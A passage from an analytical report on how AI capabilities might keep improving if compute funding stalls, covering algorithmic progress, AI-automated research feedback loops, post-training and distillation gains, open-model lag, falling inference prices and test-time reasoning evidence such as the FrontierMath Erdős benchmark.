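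The two model sizes are too close together to establish much, and the gain that was supposed to be independent of compute fell by half between them. The larger model's scores also look wrong, because both economizing techniques ended with lower error than the unmodified model and should therefore have scored at least 1. The main conclusion is still plausible: researchers could keep finding improvements if compute were frozen, but the biggest past advances, including the Transformer, produced most of their gains through scale.

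### New ideas need trials

Finding better algorithms also takes compute for experiments. Small trials use little compute but can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Other ideas work only at large scale. Ho suggests that training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, and a lab that tested the idea only at that scale might have dropped it.

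A lab with a flat budget could still run large trials. Suppose its final training run uses 10^25 FLOP and it has 10^26 FLOP a year for experiments, enough for 100 trials at a tenth of full scale. If its compute stops growing, it can still run 100 such trials next year, because the final run is not getting larger either. But it loses the chance to discover what works at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. A lab that cuts experiments to protect its final run would also lose trials at the current scale.

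### Can researchers replace experiments?

If experiments become scarce, a lab could hire more researchers or use AI systems to learn more from each experiment. Better researchers can think harder before running a trial, stop failing trials early, and make fewer coding mistakes. How far this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute, which measures how readily one can replace the other. An elasticity of 0.5 means that if compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to labour, the cheapest way to do the same research uses 0.5% less compute per researcher.

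Economists often write this as:

R = [α × L^ρ + (1−α) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is the amount of useful research, L is labour, E is experimental compute, and α is the weight on labour. The elasticity equals 1 ÷ (1−ρ). The version of the Whitfill model that includes labour assumes an elasticity of exactly 1. With the same weight of 0.67 on labour, other values give these results:

| Elasticity | Research left after halving experiments | Research left after cutting experiments by 90% | Research with 100 times the labour and the same experiments |
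|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 3× |
| 1 | 80% | 47% | 22× |
| 2 | 82% | 60% | 49× |

The elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour hardly matters for a moderate cut, but it matters a great deal if compute nearly disappears or if AI systems supply enormous amounts of research labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour could at most triple the amount of research, because researchers would spend their time waiting for results.

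Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are relatively optimistic that better algorithms could make up for limited hardware. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they consider a loop in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software ever faster. They argue that if such a loop is possible, hardware limits would not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. In that case, a funding pullback would matter little once the loop had started.

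Their case depends partly on the returns to research. The returns are 1 if doubling all the research ever done doubles algorithmic efficiency. Returns above 1 would let automated research keep accelerating. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Eth and Davidson point out that these estimates assume algorithms improve only threefold a year, which may be too slow. Ho agrees that a faster rate would raise the returns, but he thinks the same estimates count gains from larger training runs as gains from research. He also expects limits on compute to slow progress considerably. He still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in one year.

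Whitfill is less willing to pick a side. In a 2026 note for METR, he and the economist Tom Cunningham list several things that could stop an acceleration, including shortages of data, training compute, inference compute and experiments, but they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

More data from ordinary years may not settle the dispute, because labs have usually increased staff and compute together. Ho suggests studying what happens to progress when researchers run short of compute, and a pullback would create those conditions.

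### AI systems doing AI research

A lab that cannot afford more experiments might still get far more research labour from its own models. Anthropic estimated in an index published in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude also writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released an early version of its coding agent. Neither figure measures how much research has sped up, because writing code is only part of the work and a project can still spend weeks waiting for chips.

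AI labour is cheap compared with experiments. The median researcher spent about $600 a day on AI in late August 2026, up from almost nothing in February, according to a chart from an OpenAI report shown by Willison (2026). At that rate, 2,000 researchers working 250 days a year would spend $300 million, less than 1% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The average may be higher than the median, because a few researchers may run very many agents. Still, a lab short of money would have little reason to cut this spending first.

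Whether AI research could sustain itself depends on how strongly each improvement leads to the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) multiply the strengths of the links in this feedback loop. For instance, if a 10% better model speeds up research by 6%, and that speedup makes the next model 5% better than it would otherwise have been, the loop returns half of the original improvement. Their rough calculation suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, but is getting stronger. They also consider the possibility that AI becomes better at AI-research benchmarks without becoming much better at other valuable work.

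*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the threshold as a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of models if the number is above 1, and the effects fade if it is below 1. A lab could cross the threshold before anyone noticed faster progress, or make rapid progress without crossing it. The speed of progress in 2026 therefore does not show that AI research could continue without growing compute.

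Feedback below the threshold would not cancel a pullback. If each improvement leads to another that is half as large, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or twice the original improvement. If a pullback halves the original improvement, the total halves too. To restore the old total, each improvement would have to lead to another that is three quarters as large. Feedback might strengthen that much as models improve, but a shortage of compute would make that less likely, because AI systems doing research need compute for experiments as much as human researchers do.

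In a Tightening, experimental compute would still double each year while AI labour became cheaper and better. Research by AI could plausibly offset much of the loss, and the exact elasticity would not matter much. In a Freeze, experimental compute would grow by only 30% a year while the number of capable AI researchers could grow many times faster, so the outcome would depend on the elasticity. If it is 2, algorithmic progress could speed up despite the flat budget. If it is 0.5, most of the new researchers would lack the compute to test their ideas.

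A Crash would also limit AI systems that do research, because without new frontier training runs they would improve only through cheaper methods. They could still test ideas at small scale and improve the data. They might also accumulate ideas that can only be proven in large runs, which labs could try quickly once funding returned.

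## What existing models can gain without a new large training run

A lab that can't pay for another frontier run still has the model from its last one. It can train that model further, connect it to tools, write better software around it, or use it to train smaller models. These methods usually cost far less than a new run, but some of the gains come only once, and some make existing abilities cheaper without improving the best model.

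### How developers improve a finished model

Fine-tuning a model on a small set of examples, such as expert solutions to tax problems, soon teaches it most of what they contain, so further gains require new examples. Reinforcement learning is easier to repeat because it needs only new tasks that the model sometimes solves, though it can become expensive when used to train the model to reason at length.

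Tools let a model look up a fact or run a calculation instead of guessing. A model gains only once from learning to use a web browser, but a new database can help it later without any training.

The software around a model, often called scaffolding or a harness, controls the model's inputs and actions at each step. A coding harness might prompt the model for a plan, run the code it writes, and send back the error messages. Developers can keep improving a harness without changing the model's weights. More elaborate harnesses tend to make each task more expensive because they call the model many times.

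In distillation, a large "teacher" model generates answers or explanations, and a smaller "student" model trains on them. Once the student has learned what it can from one teacher, it needs a better teacher to improve much further.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such techniques by converting their benefits into training compute:

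compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the training compute an unmodified model would need to match the improved score. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 50% on a test, and fine-tuning raises its score to 60%. If an unmodified model would need 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training to score 60%, the compute-equivalent gain is 5.

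Davidson and colleagues took their data from published papers. One case was Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that researchers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and used about 20 times as much training compute. On those tests, the gain from fine-tuning was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute at least 20-fold, though the fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. The comparison may overstate the gain, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, before developers learned from the Chinchilla rule how to use training compute more efficiently.

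| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as share of original training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human examples and ratings (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science and maths text | About 5 in science; over 67 in maths | 10% | Unchanged |
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
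| Agent software (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Distillation from a larger model | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" found that most of the techniques it surveyed improved benchmark performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and that fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The gains were often narrow, whereas more training compute tends to help with almost everything. InstructGPT's fine-tuning, for example, mainly made it better at following instructions. The cost of distillation also excludes the cost of training the teacher model.

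These figures are now mostly out of date because leading models already follow instructions, use tools and reason step by step. A lab could not get the same gains again during a pullback. Davidson and colleagues also left open how much the techniques help when combined, and whether they help larger models as much.

### A newer estimate

The models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offer a more recent test. Epoch AI gives their estimated training compute and their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

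| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (base) | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |

The small increases in compute suggest that DeepSeek kept training the same base model instead of starting again. If so, the model gained 13 points in a year, about as much as the frontier did, with only 27% more training compute.

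Older model families give a rough idea of how much compute that gain would otherwise have taken. In Meta's Llama 2 family, five times as much compute added 7.9 points. In Yi, a Chinese family, 4.7 times as much added 13.3 points. At those rates, matching V3.2 without the extra training would have taken roughly 5 to 16 times V3's compute. The range is uncertain because the Llama and Yi models were much smaller than V3.

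A frontier lab should not expect to repeat the whole gain, because V3 was a raw base model and part of its improvement came from ordinary post-training and from learning to reason. Frontier labs have already taken both steps with their models. The step from R1 to V3.2 is a better guide, because both models could already reason. It added 4.3 points in six months, or about 8 a year, which is 60% of the frontier's recent pace. But the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, and DeepSeek may have learned from the outputs of stronger American models. The compute figures also leave out DeepSeek's experiments.

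Improving the harness, the software that runs a model on a task, can also produce large gains without changing the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that requires AI systems to work out unfamiliar games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own methods for managing context, according to SentiSense's *GPT-6 Astra is cheaper than Anthropic's best, not smarter*. A lab with no money for training could still do this kind of work. But games with clear rules probably suit this approach better than most tasks do, and there is almost no room left to improve on this benchmark.

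### How quickly other developers catch up

Further training and better software can advance the frontier of AI capability, while distillation and cheaper models mostly spread frontier capabilities to more developers and users. A plateau would mean only that the frontier had stopped moving, and its capabilities could keep spreading for some time afterward.

One measure of how quickly AI capabilities spread is how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, trail closed ones. The best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026, according to Epoch AI. The average lag from 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

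Four months is probably too low an estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it was not clearly worse than an earlier closed one. When it required the open model to have a higher score, the lag was six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's usual 14 points a year.

Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't train for. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on the organization's test of furniture assembly.

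How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on what the leading labs have just invented. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, but the first really capable open reasoning model appeared only four months after OpenAI previewed o1.

### Falling prices

The same ability also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025, which accounts for newer models that charge less per token (a fragment of text) but use more tokens. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

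By one estimate, better algorithms cut AI prices about threefold a year, and better chips and stronger competition account for the rest of the fall. If chip performance per dollar kept improving at its historical rate of about 30% a year, algorithms and chips together would cut prices about fourfold a year. A pullback could slow or reverse the part due to competition if some providers failed and others raised their prices.

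Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* gives a similar overall range. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. Its tokens cost more, but the total cost fell to about a third in eight months, equivalent to a fivefold fall per year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a 13-fold fall per year.

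*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall. It combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores to estimate the price per token at constant quality. That price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%) from January 2025 to July 2026, but did not fall in the last seven months of that period.

Most of this disagreement probably comes from what each study measures. Zhu's index covers models across the whole market, while the faster estimates track the lowest price of reaching a given score. A customer who always switches to the best-value model would see prices fall much faster than Zhu's average. Zhu also uses prices per token, which leave out any savings from models that need fewer tokens.

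Customers care more about the price of a finished task. Zhu published a result on this in August 2026 but withdrew it in November, because the data could not show whether the price had risen or fallen. The token counts in the data came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had applied them to every earlier month. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they cannot be used to test the 13-fold estimate.

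OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* that Sol nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at coding, computer use and professional work for a fifth of the price. Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, against $10 and $50 for Astra. If Sol needed twice as many tokens for the same job, the job would cost two-fifths as much as with Astra. These are customer prices, which may differ from what the models cost OpenAI to run.

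Serving customers with less compute could help a lab keep up its research when its total supply is fixed. Suppose it uses 50 units of compute to serve customers and 50 for research and training. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to serve the same requests to a third, the lab could move 33 units to research and increase it by two thirds. But lower prices attract more use, and customers often want the newest model instead of a cheaper version of the old one. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

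### Could followers keep improving if the leaders stopped?

A student model can learn from a teacher model's answers, but copying them is unlikely to make it much better than the teacher. If the best model stopped improving, gains from distillation should shrink as other models approached its level. An open-weight developer that was 8 ECI points behind and gaining 14 points a year would catch up in about seven months, and would then need its own discoveries to keep improving. Much smaller models could keep learning from the same teacher for longer because they start further behind.

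Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that Chinese developers' progress might slow if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, because Chinese developers use American models to generate training data and concentrate on areas where those models have already succeeded. The paper does not measure this effect, but its argument fits how little compute followers need. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, a score of 148.2. GPT-5, released five months earlier, scored 150 with an estimated 11 times as much training compute. Better algorithms could explain part of the difference in compute, and the compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

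Price declines may have a similar limit. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the price for the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. Models had reached the lowest range much earlier. If prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a new level, they would fall more slowly once the leading models stopped reaching new levels. The rates may also differ for other reasons, such as how well distillation works at each level.

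The main reason to doubt this limit is that some training data doesn't need a stronger teacher. In one method that Davidson and colleagues describe, models write programming puzzles and solutions, a computer checks the solutions, and the models train on the correct ones. This used about 0.04% as much compute as the original training. Reinforcement learning also lets a model discover solutions that no teacher gave it. Both methods work best where a computer can check the answer, so followers would probably keep improving longer at programming and mathematics than at legal advice or writing.

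Leading labs do not always release their most capable models, so a lab could stop large training runs and still distil an unreleased model into cheaper ones for a while. Customers would see progress even though the lab's best model had not changed.

### Learning to use the models that exist

Users can get better results from an unchanged model by giving it clearer instructions. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested a coding agent on five software problems, each described in eleven ways. On one problem, the agent succeeded 47% of the time with the original description at its lowest reasoning setting. With the other ten descriptions, which were more structured, it succeeded in 99.6% of attempts across all reasoning settings.

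Higher reasoning settings also raised success to 99% on the original description, so on this problem clear instructions could replace extra inference compute. The agent nearly always solved four of the five problems anyway, which left little room for improvement. On the fifth, none of the descriptions made the agent fully reliable. Better instructions can help a lot when a task is poorly described, but this study is too small to show how often that happens at work.

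Models still have plenty of room to improve at ordinary jobs. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Better instructions and software might close part of that gap, but fixing some of the failures would probably require a better model.

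Firms would also take time to reorganise work around AI, collect the internal documents a model needs, and learn which results to check. Their gains could continue for years after model progress stopped, then fade as most firms finished these changes.

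## Reasoning for longer at the time of use

A model can often solve harder problems, without any change to its weights, if it uses more compute on the answer. Customers pay for this extra compute as they use it, so a lab needs less upfront money from investors than it does for a training run. The approach still needs chips, and it works best when someone can check the answer.

### How a model uses the extra compute

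A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it writes. To solve a problem that needs more, it has to write down intermediate steps and build on them. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought.

Models learn to use long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. Over many rounds, a model gets better at checking its results and dropping an approach that isn't working.

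Repeated attempts are simpler. The software runs the same question many times and picks an answer by testing each one or by taking the most common one (majority voting).

Search evaluates work before it is finished. The model proposes several possible next steps, a second model called a verifier scores them, and the software continues from the best ones. This avoids spending compute on finishing attempts that went wrong early.

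The best method depends on the problem. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that adapting how compute was used to each question's difficulty was more than four times as efficient as generating many answers and keeping the best. On questions that a small model sometimes got right, extra compute let it beat a model 14 times larger.

*Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a model with 32 billion weights on mathematics problems. One long chain of reasoning used tokens more efficiently than majority voting, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because the attempts ran at the same time.

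### Recognising a right answer

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a probability p of being right, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts is right is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 2%, ten attempts include at least one right answer 18% of the time, and a hundred attempts do so 87% of the time. But a right answer is useful only if someone can pick it out. The table compares a perfect checker with one that accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. In both cases, the software chooses at random among the answers the checker accepts.

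| Attempts | Perfect checker | Checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers | No checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 15% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 29% | 2% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 29% | 2% |

With the imperfect checker, success never rises above 29%, because more than twice as many wrong answers as right ones pass. Majority voting can do even worse. If the right answer comes up 2% of the time and a common mistake 10% of the time, adding votes makes the mistake more likely to win.

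Real problems also differ in difficulty, which makes repeated attempts less useful than the formula suggests. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open model, fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts, beating the best single-attempt result at the time, 43%. If every bug had a 15.9% chance of being fixed on each try, 27 attempts would have fixed 99% of them. Instead, the model fixed some bugs easily and others almost never.

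### The cost of answering compared with training

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with N weights on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. Generating a token needs only the prediction, or about 2N operations. After the model has generated about 3D tokens, serving it has used as much compute as training it did, since 2N × 3D = 6ND.

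DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Epoch AI therefore estimates that its main training run took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Serving the model would take as much compute after about 44 trillion tokens, or 44 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. If each answer were ten times longer, 4.4 billion answers would take the same compute. A service that gave a billion answers a day would then match the training run in about four days instead of 44.

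This formula underestimates the compute needed for very long answers, because for each new token the model must also process everything it has written so far. It also counts only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

### How scores rise with effort

OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 with two charts of scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students. One showed scores rising as the model used more compute on each question, and the other showed them rising as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning. Ord calculates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. He finds similar gains for Anthropic's first reasoning model and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. With other models and benchmarks,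 scores rose more slowly or levelled off below 80%.

If this pattern holds, each additional 30 points costs ten times as much as the previous 30. Longer reasoning can therefore improve a model quickly at first and then become very expensive.

OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use more compute on each question, show how much the extra compute helps across a wider range of tests. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the Pro version scored 1.8 points higher than the standard one for GPT-5.2, 2.1 points higher for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 points higher for GPT-5.5. At the recent pace of frontier progress, gains of this size take between one and a half and two and a half months. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so it is too early to say whether newer models benefit more from extra compute.

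The best public evidence on very expensive reasoning comes from mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems that Paul Erdős had posed or studied, chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs, so correct answers are easy to recognise.

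In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom report that five models made one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. The paper puts the expected cost at about $10,000 per solution, which it suggests is modest for an important open problem.

A pricing mistake accidentally gave Astra almost twice the intended budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used those of a cheaper model, and attempts that ran out of money had actually spent $545 to $572. With the larger budget, Astra solved only one more problem, in an attempt that cost $405. Epoch AI left that solution out of the score.

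Epoch AI then made more attempts with larger budgets and different software around the model. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems at a total cost of over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solution. These trials were not systematic, so they do not show exactly how success rises with spending.

Astra's successes were very uneven. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but failed in all 172 attempts at 56 others. If every problem had been equally hard, about 12 of those 172 attempts should have succeeded. Many more attempts might still solve a few of the 56, since 172 failures are compatible with an average success rate of up to 1.7%. But at roughly $1,100 per attempt, trying one problem 100 times would cost about $110,000.

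The benchmark may also underestimate Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

### Did reasoning speed up progress in 2024?

Epoch AI dates the acceleration of its capabilities index to April 2024. The best score rose by about 8.3 points a year before then and about 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Growth in METR's time horizons accelerated less, by 40%, in October 2024.

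OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, after the end of that interval. They could still have caused the change, because Epoch AI's calculation required the old and new trend lines to meet, which left no room for a sudden jump. If reasoning models caused such a jump, the calculation would place the change too early.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did allow for a jump. It tested how well eight types of trend predicted later results on four measures. On three of them (the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score), separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

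Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, in which models have five tries to submit working code and no outside tools. Labs have not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks like these. The three measures on which progress did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so progress in other areas may have changed less. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change harder to detect.

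The strongest evidence that reasoning caused the acceleration is that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, while non-reasoning models gained only 6. But non-reasoning models sped up in 2024 too. On Epoch AI's figures, their top score rose by only 0.3 points from March 2023 to February 2024, and then by 11 points over the following year. GPT-4's score, the starting point, is uncertain by about four or five points in either direction, so the true early gain may have been larger. Still, better training or data probably caused some of the acceleration.

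The effect of longer reasoning is also hard to separate from the effect of the training that made it useful, because labs expanded reinforcement learning and inference compute within the same few months. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing reinforcement learning for chains of thought as a new focus of scaling in 2024. If the training mattered most, a lab could not reproduce the acceleration during a pullback just by letting its models reason for longer.

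### Ord's case that the gains are too expensive

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that AI companies will soon run out of affordable ways to improve reasoning. He thinks most of the original gain came from letting models write more. In one comparison, Anthropic's reasoning model did only slightly better than its non-reasoning predecessor when both wrote the same amount. Most of the improvement came from chains of reasoning about 30 times longer, which a lab pays for every time someone uses the model.

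More reinforcement learning could make each token more useful, but Ord estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. In o1's charts, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the AIME score only from about 33% to 66%. Later models fit the same pattern. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score.

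Scaling up reinforcement learning took little extra compute while it was a tiny part of training. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training amount, or by 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that amount, which is 5.5 times as much compute. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point in July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading labs were close.

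In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agreed that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but considered the 10,000-fold figure unreliable. The figure came from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and better methods may have improved the returns since. In one small-scale study, each tenfold increase in compute raised scores more than twice as much with a newer method as with an older one. Ord had found a version of the o1 charts with relative compute marked, so the missing numbers are a weaker objection than the small number of data points.

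Epoch AI also noted that the price of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, which would cancel out a 30-fold increase in the cost of an answer in one and a half to two years. In its example, copying a complex economic website costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it, and would cost $500 two years later at the fastest rate. The decline might slow, because very small models may never become good at long tasks and distilled models tend to be less reliable than benchmarks suggest.

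Epoch AI's reply is convincing for existing abilities. It is a weaker answer to Ord's concern about the frontier, because a lab that reaches a new level every few months pays the highest price each time. Gundlach and colleagues measured a rise in the cost of running frontier models, which supports Ord's concern.

### Larger tasks or more expensive work?

Spending per task can also rise because the tasks are larger, just as ten hours of a person's work costs more than one hour at the same wage. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* therefore compares the cost of AI work with the length of the task, and finds moderate evidence that the hourly cost at the frontier was rising exponentially.

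Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagree. They argue in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that the important measure is the cost of AI work as a share of what a person would charge. If that share stays constant as tasks get longer, progress can continue without AI becoming more expensive than people. Redwood Research later found that the share had not risen across successive frontier models. Even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost of each task, time horizons doubled about every three months.

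The two sides partly disagree about METR's cost data. In a forum discussion of the distinction, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood replied that METR's cost curves come from stopping an agent early. An agent that knew its budget from the start might do better for the same money, so the curves could make AI work look more expensive than it has to be.

If Redwood is right, customers could afford much longer reasoning than they buy now. But most recent progress would also have come from better models, so a pullback that slowed training would threaten further progress more than it would if Redwood is wrong.

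### Longer reasoning in a pullback

Longer reasoning is easier to fund than a training run when investors withdraw, especially if chip rents fall after a bust. A lab has to pay for a whole training run before it can sell the result, but it can introduce longer reasoning gradually, starting with customers who will pay for it, and use the revenue to rent more chips.

Ord cites two older estimates, one from board games, that matching the effect of 100 times as much training compute takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. At that rough rate, a lab would need 4^1.5 = 8 times as much compute per answer to replace one year of fourfold growth in training compute.

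Greenblatt similarly guesses that, for tasks with easily checked results, 8 times as much inference compute might double the length of task a model can complete once the easy gains are gone. In the Whitfill model, quadrupling training compute without changing the algorithms lets AI complete tasks 1.9 times as long.

If training compute stayed flat for three years, the lab would need 8^3 = 512 times as much compute per answer to make up for it. If inference also became four times cheaper each year, as better chips and algorithms might allow, the cost per answer would rise eightfold. A task that AI now does for 1/32 of the human cost would then cost a quarter of what a person would charge, which many customers would still pay.

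The exchange rate is unlikely to hold that far. Ord's evidence on reasoning models covers only about a 100-fold increase in inference compute, and returns often level off. Longer reasoning also wouldn't replace the discoveries lost when a lab cuts its experiments.

The supply of inference compute would be a problem even if the exchange rate held. On a flat inference budget, a lab that spent eight times as much on each answer could answer only an eighth as many requests. Epoch AI expects a compute shortage to raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones, although efficiency gains could soon make those smaller models as good as today's best.

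The world's chips could support a lot of reasoning if labs could afford to rent them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. The estimate includes chips not yet delivered, so a Crash that cancelled orders would reduce it.

Customers also have to be willing and able to pay for longer reasoning. If a normal answer costs 5 cents, one with 100 times as much reasoning costs $5. A company might pay that to fix a serious software bug, but few people would pay it for a recipe. Some heavy users of AI are start-ups that depend on investors themselves, so a pullback that ended a lab's training run could also take away some of its best customers.

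### Can longer reasoning raise a model's ceiling?

Repeated attempts don't help with a problem the model has no chance of solving, so they mainly bring out abilities it already has. Longer chains of reasoning can do more, because each step builds on earlier ones and the model can reach results it could never produce in a short answer. But errors build up, and eventually more compute adds little. Greenblatt expects better models to handle longer tasks before this happens.

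A model may already be able to do much more than people expect. Nobody had solved the Erdős problems before Astra did, and its four proofs of one of them used three distinct arguments. Users may also fail to ask existing models the right questions. After OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems, two older models proved one of the same results in ordinary chats, according to a comment in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Knowing which problem was solvable probably helped.

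Evidence also suggests that longer reasoning has a limit that only training can raise. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning has let models do tasks, including many of METR's, that they could not do before with any amount of inference compute. Astra's 172 failures are consistent with such a limit, although they do not prove that it could not have solved those problems.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Those solutions could reflect a better model, more compute per problem, or both. Running the same model with different amounts of compute per problem would help separate the two effects.

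A lab could also train the model on checked answers from its own long reasoning, much as researchers have done with programming puzzles. If the model solves a type of problem 2% of the time, 100 attempts at each problem will usually produce a right answer to train on. After training, the model might need only a few attempts, and it might be able to solve harder problems without a new pre-training run. However, Ord's estimates suggest that the reinforcement learning would become expensive. The method also depends on a good checker. At the same 2% success rate, if the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers, 71% of the answers collected for training would be wrong.

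## Memory and learning after training

An agent that works out how a company's accounting software behaves usually has to work it out again the next day. If models could remember what they learn, they might keep improving through use even if no lab could pay for a new large training run.

### Why a model keeps nothing

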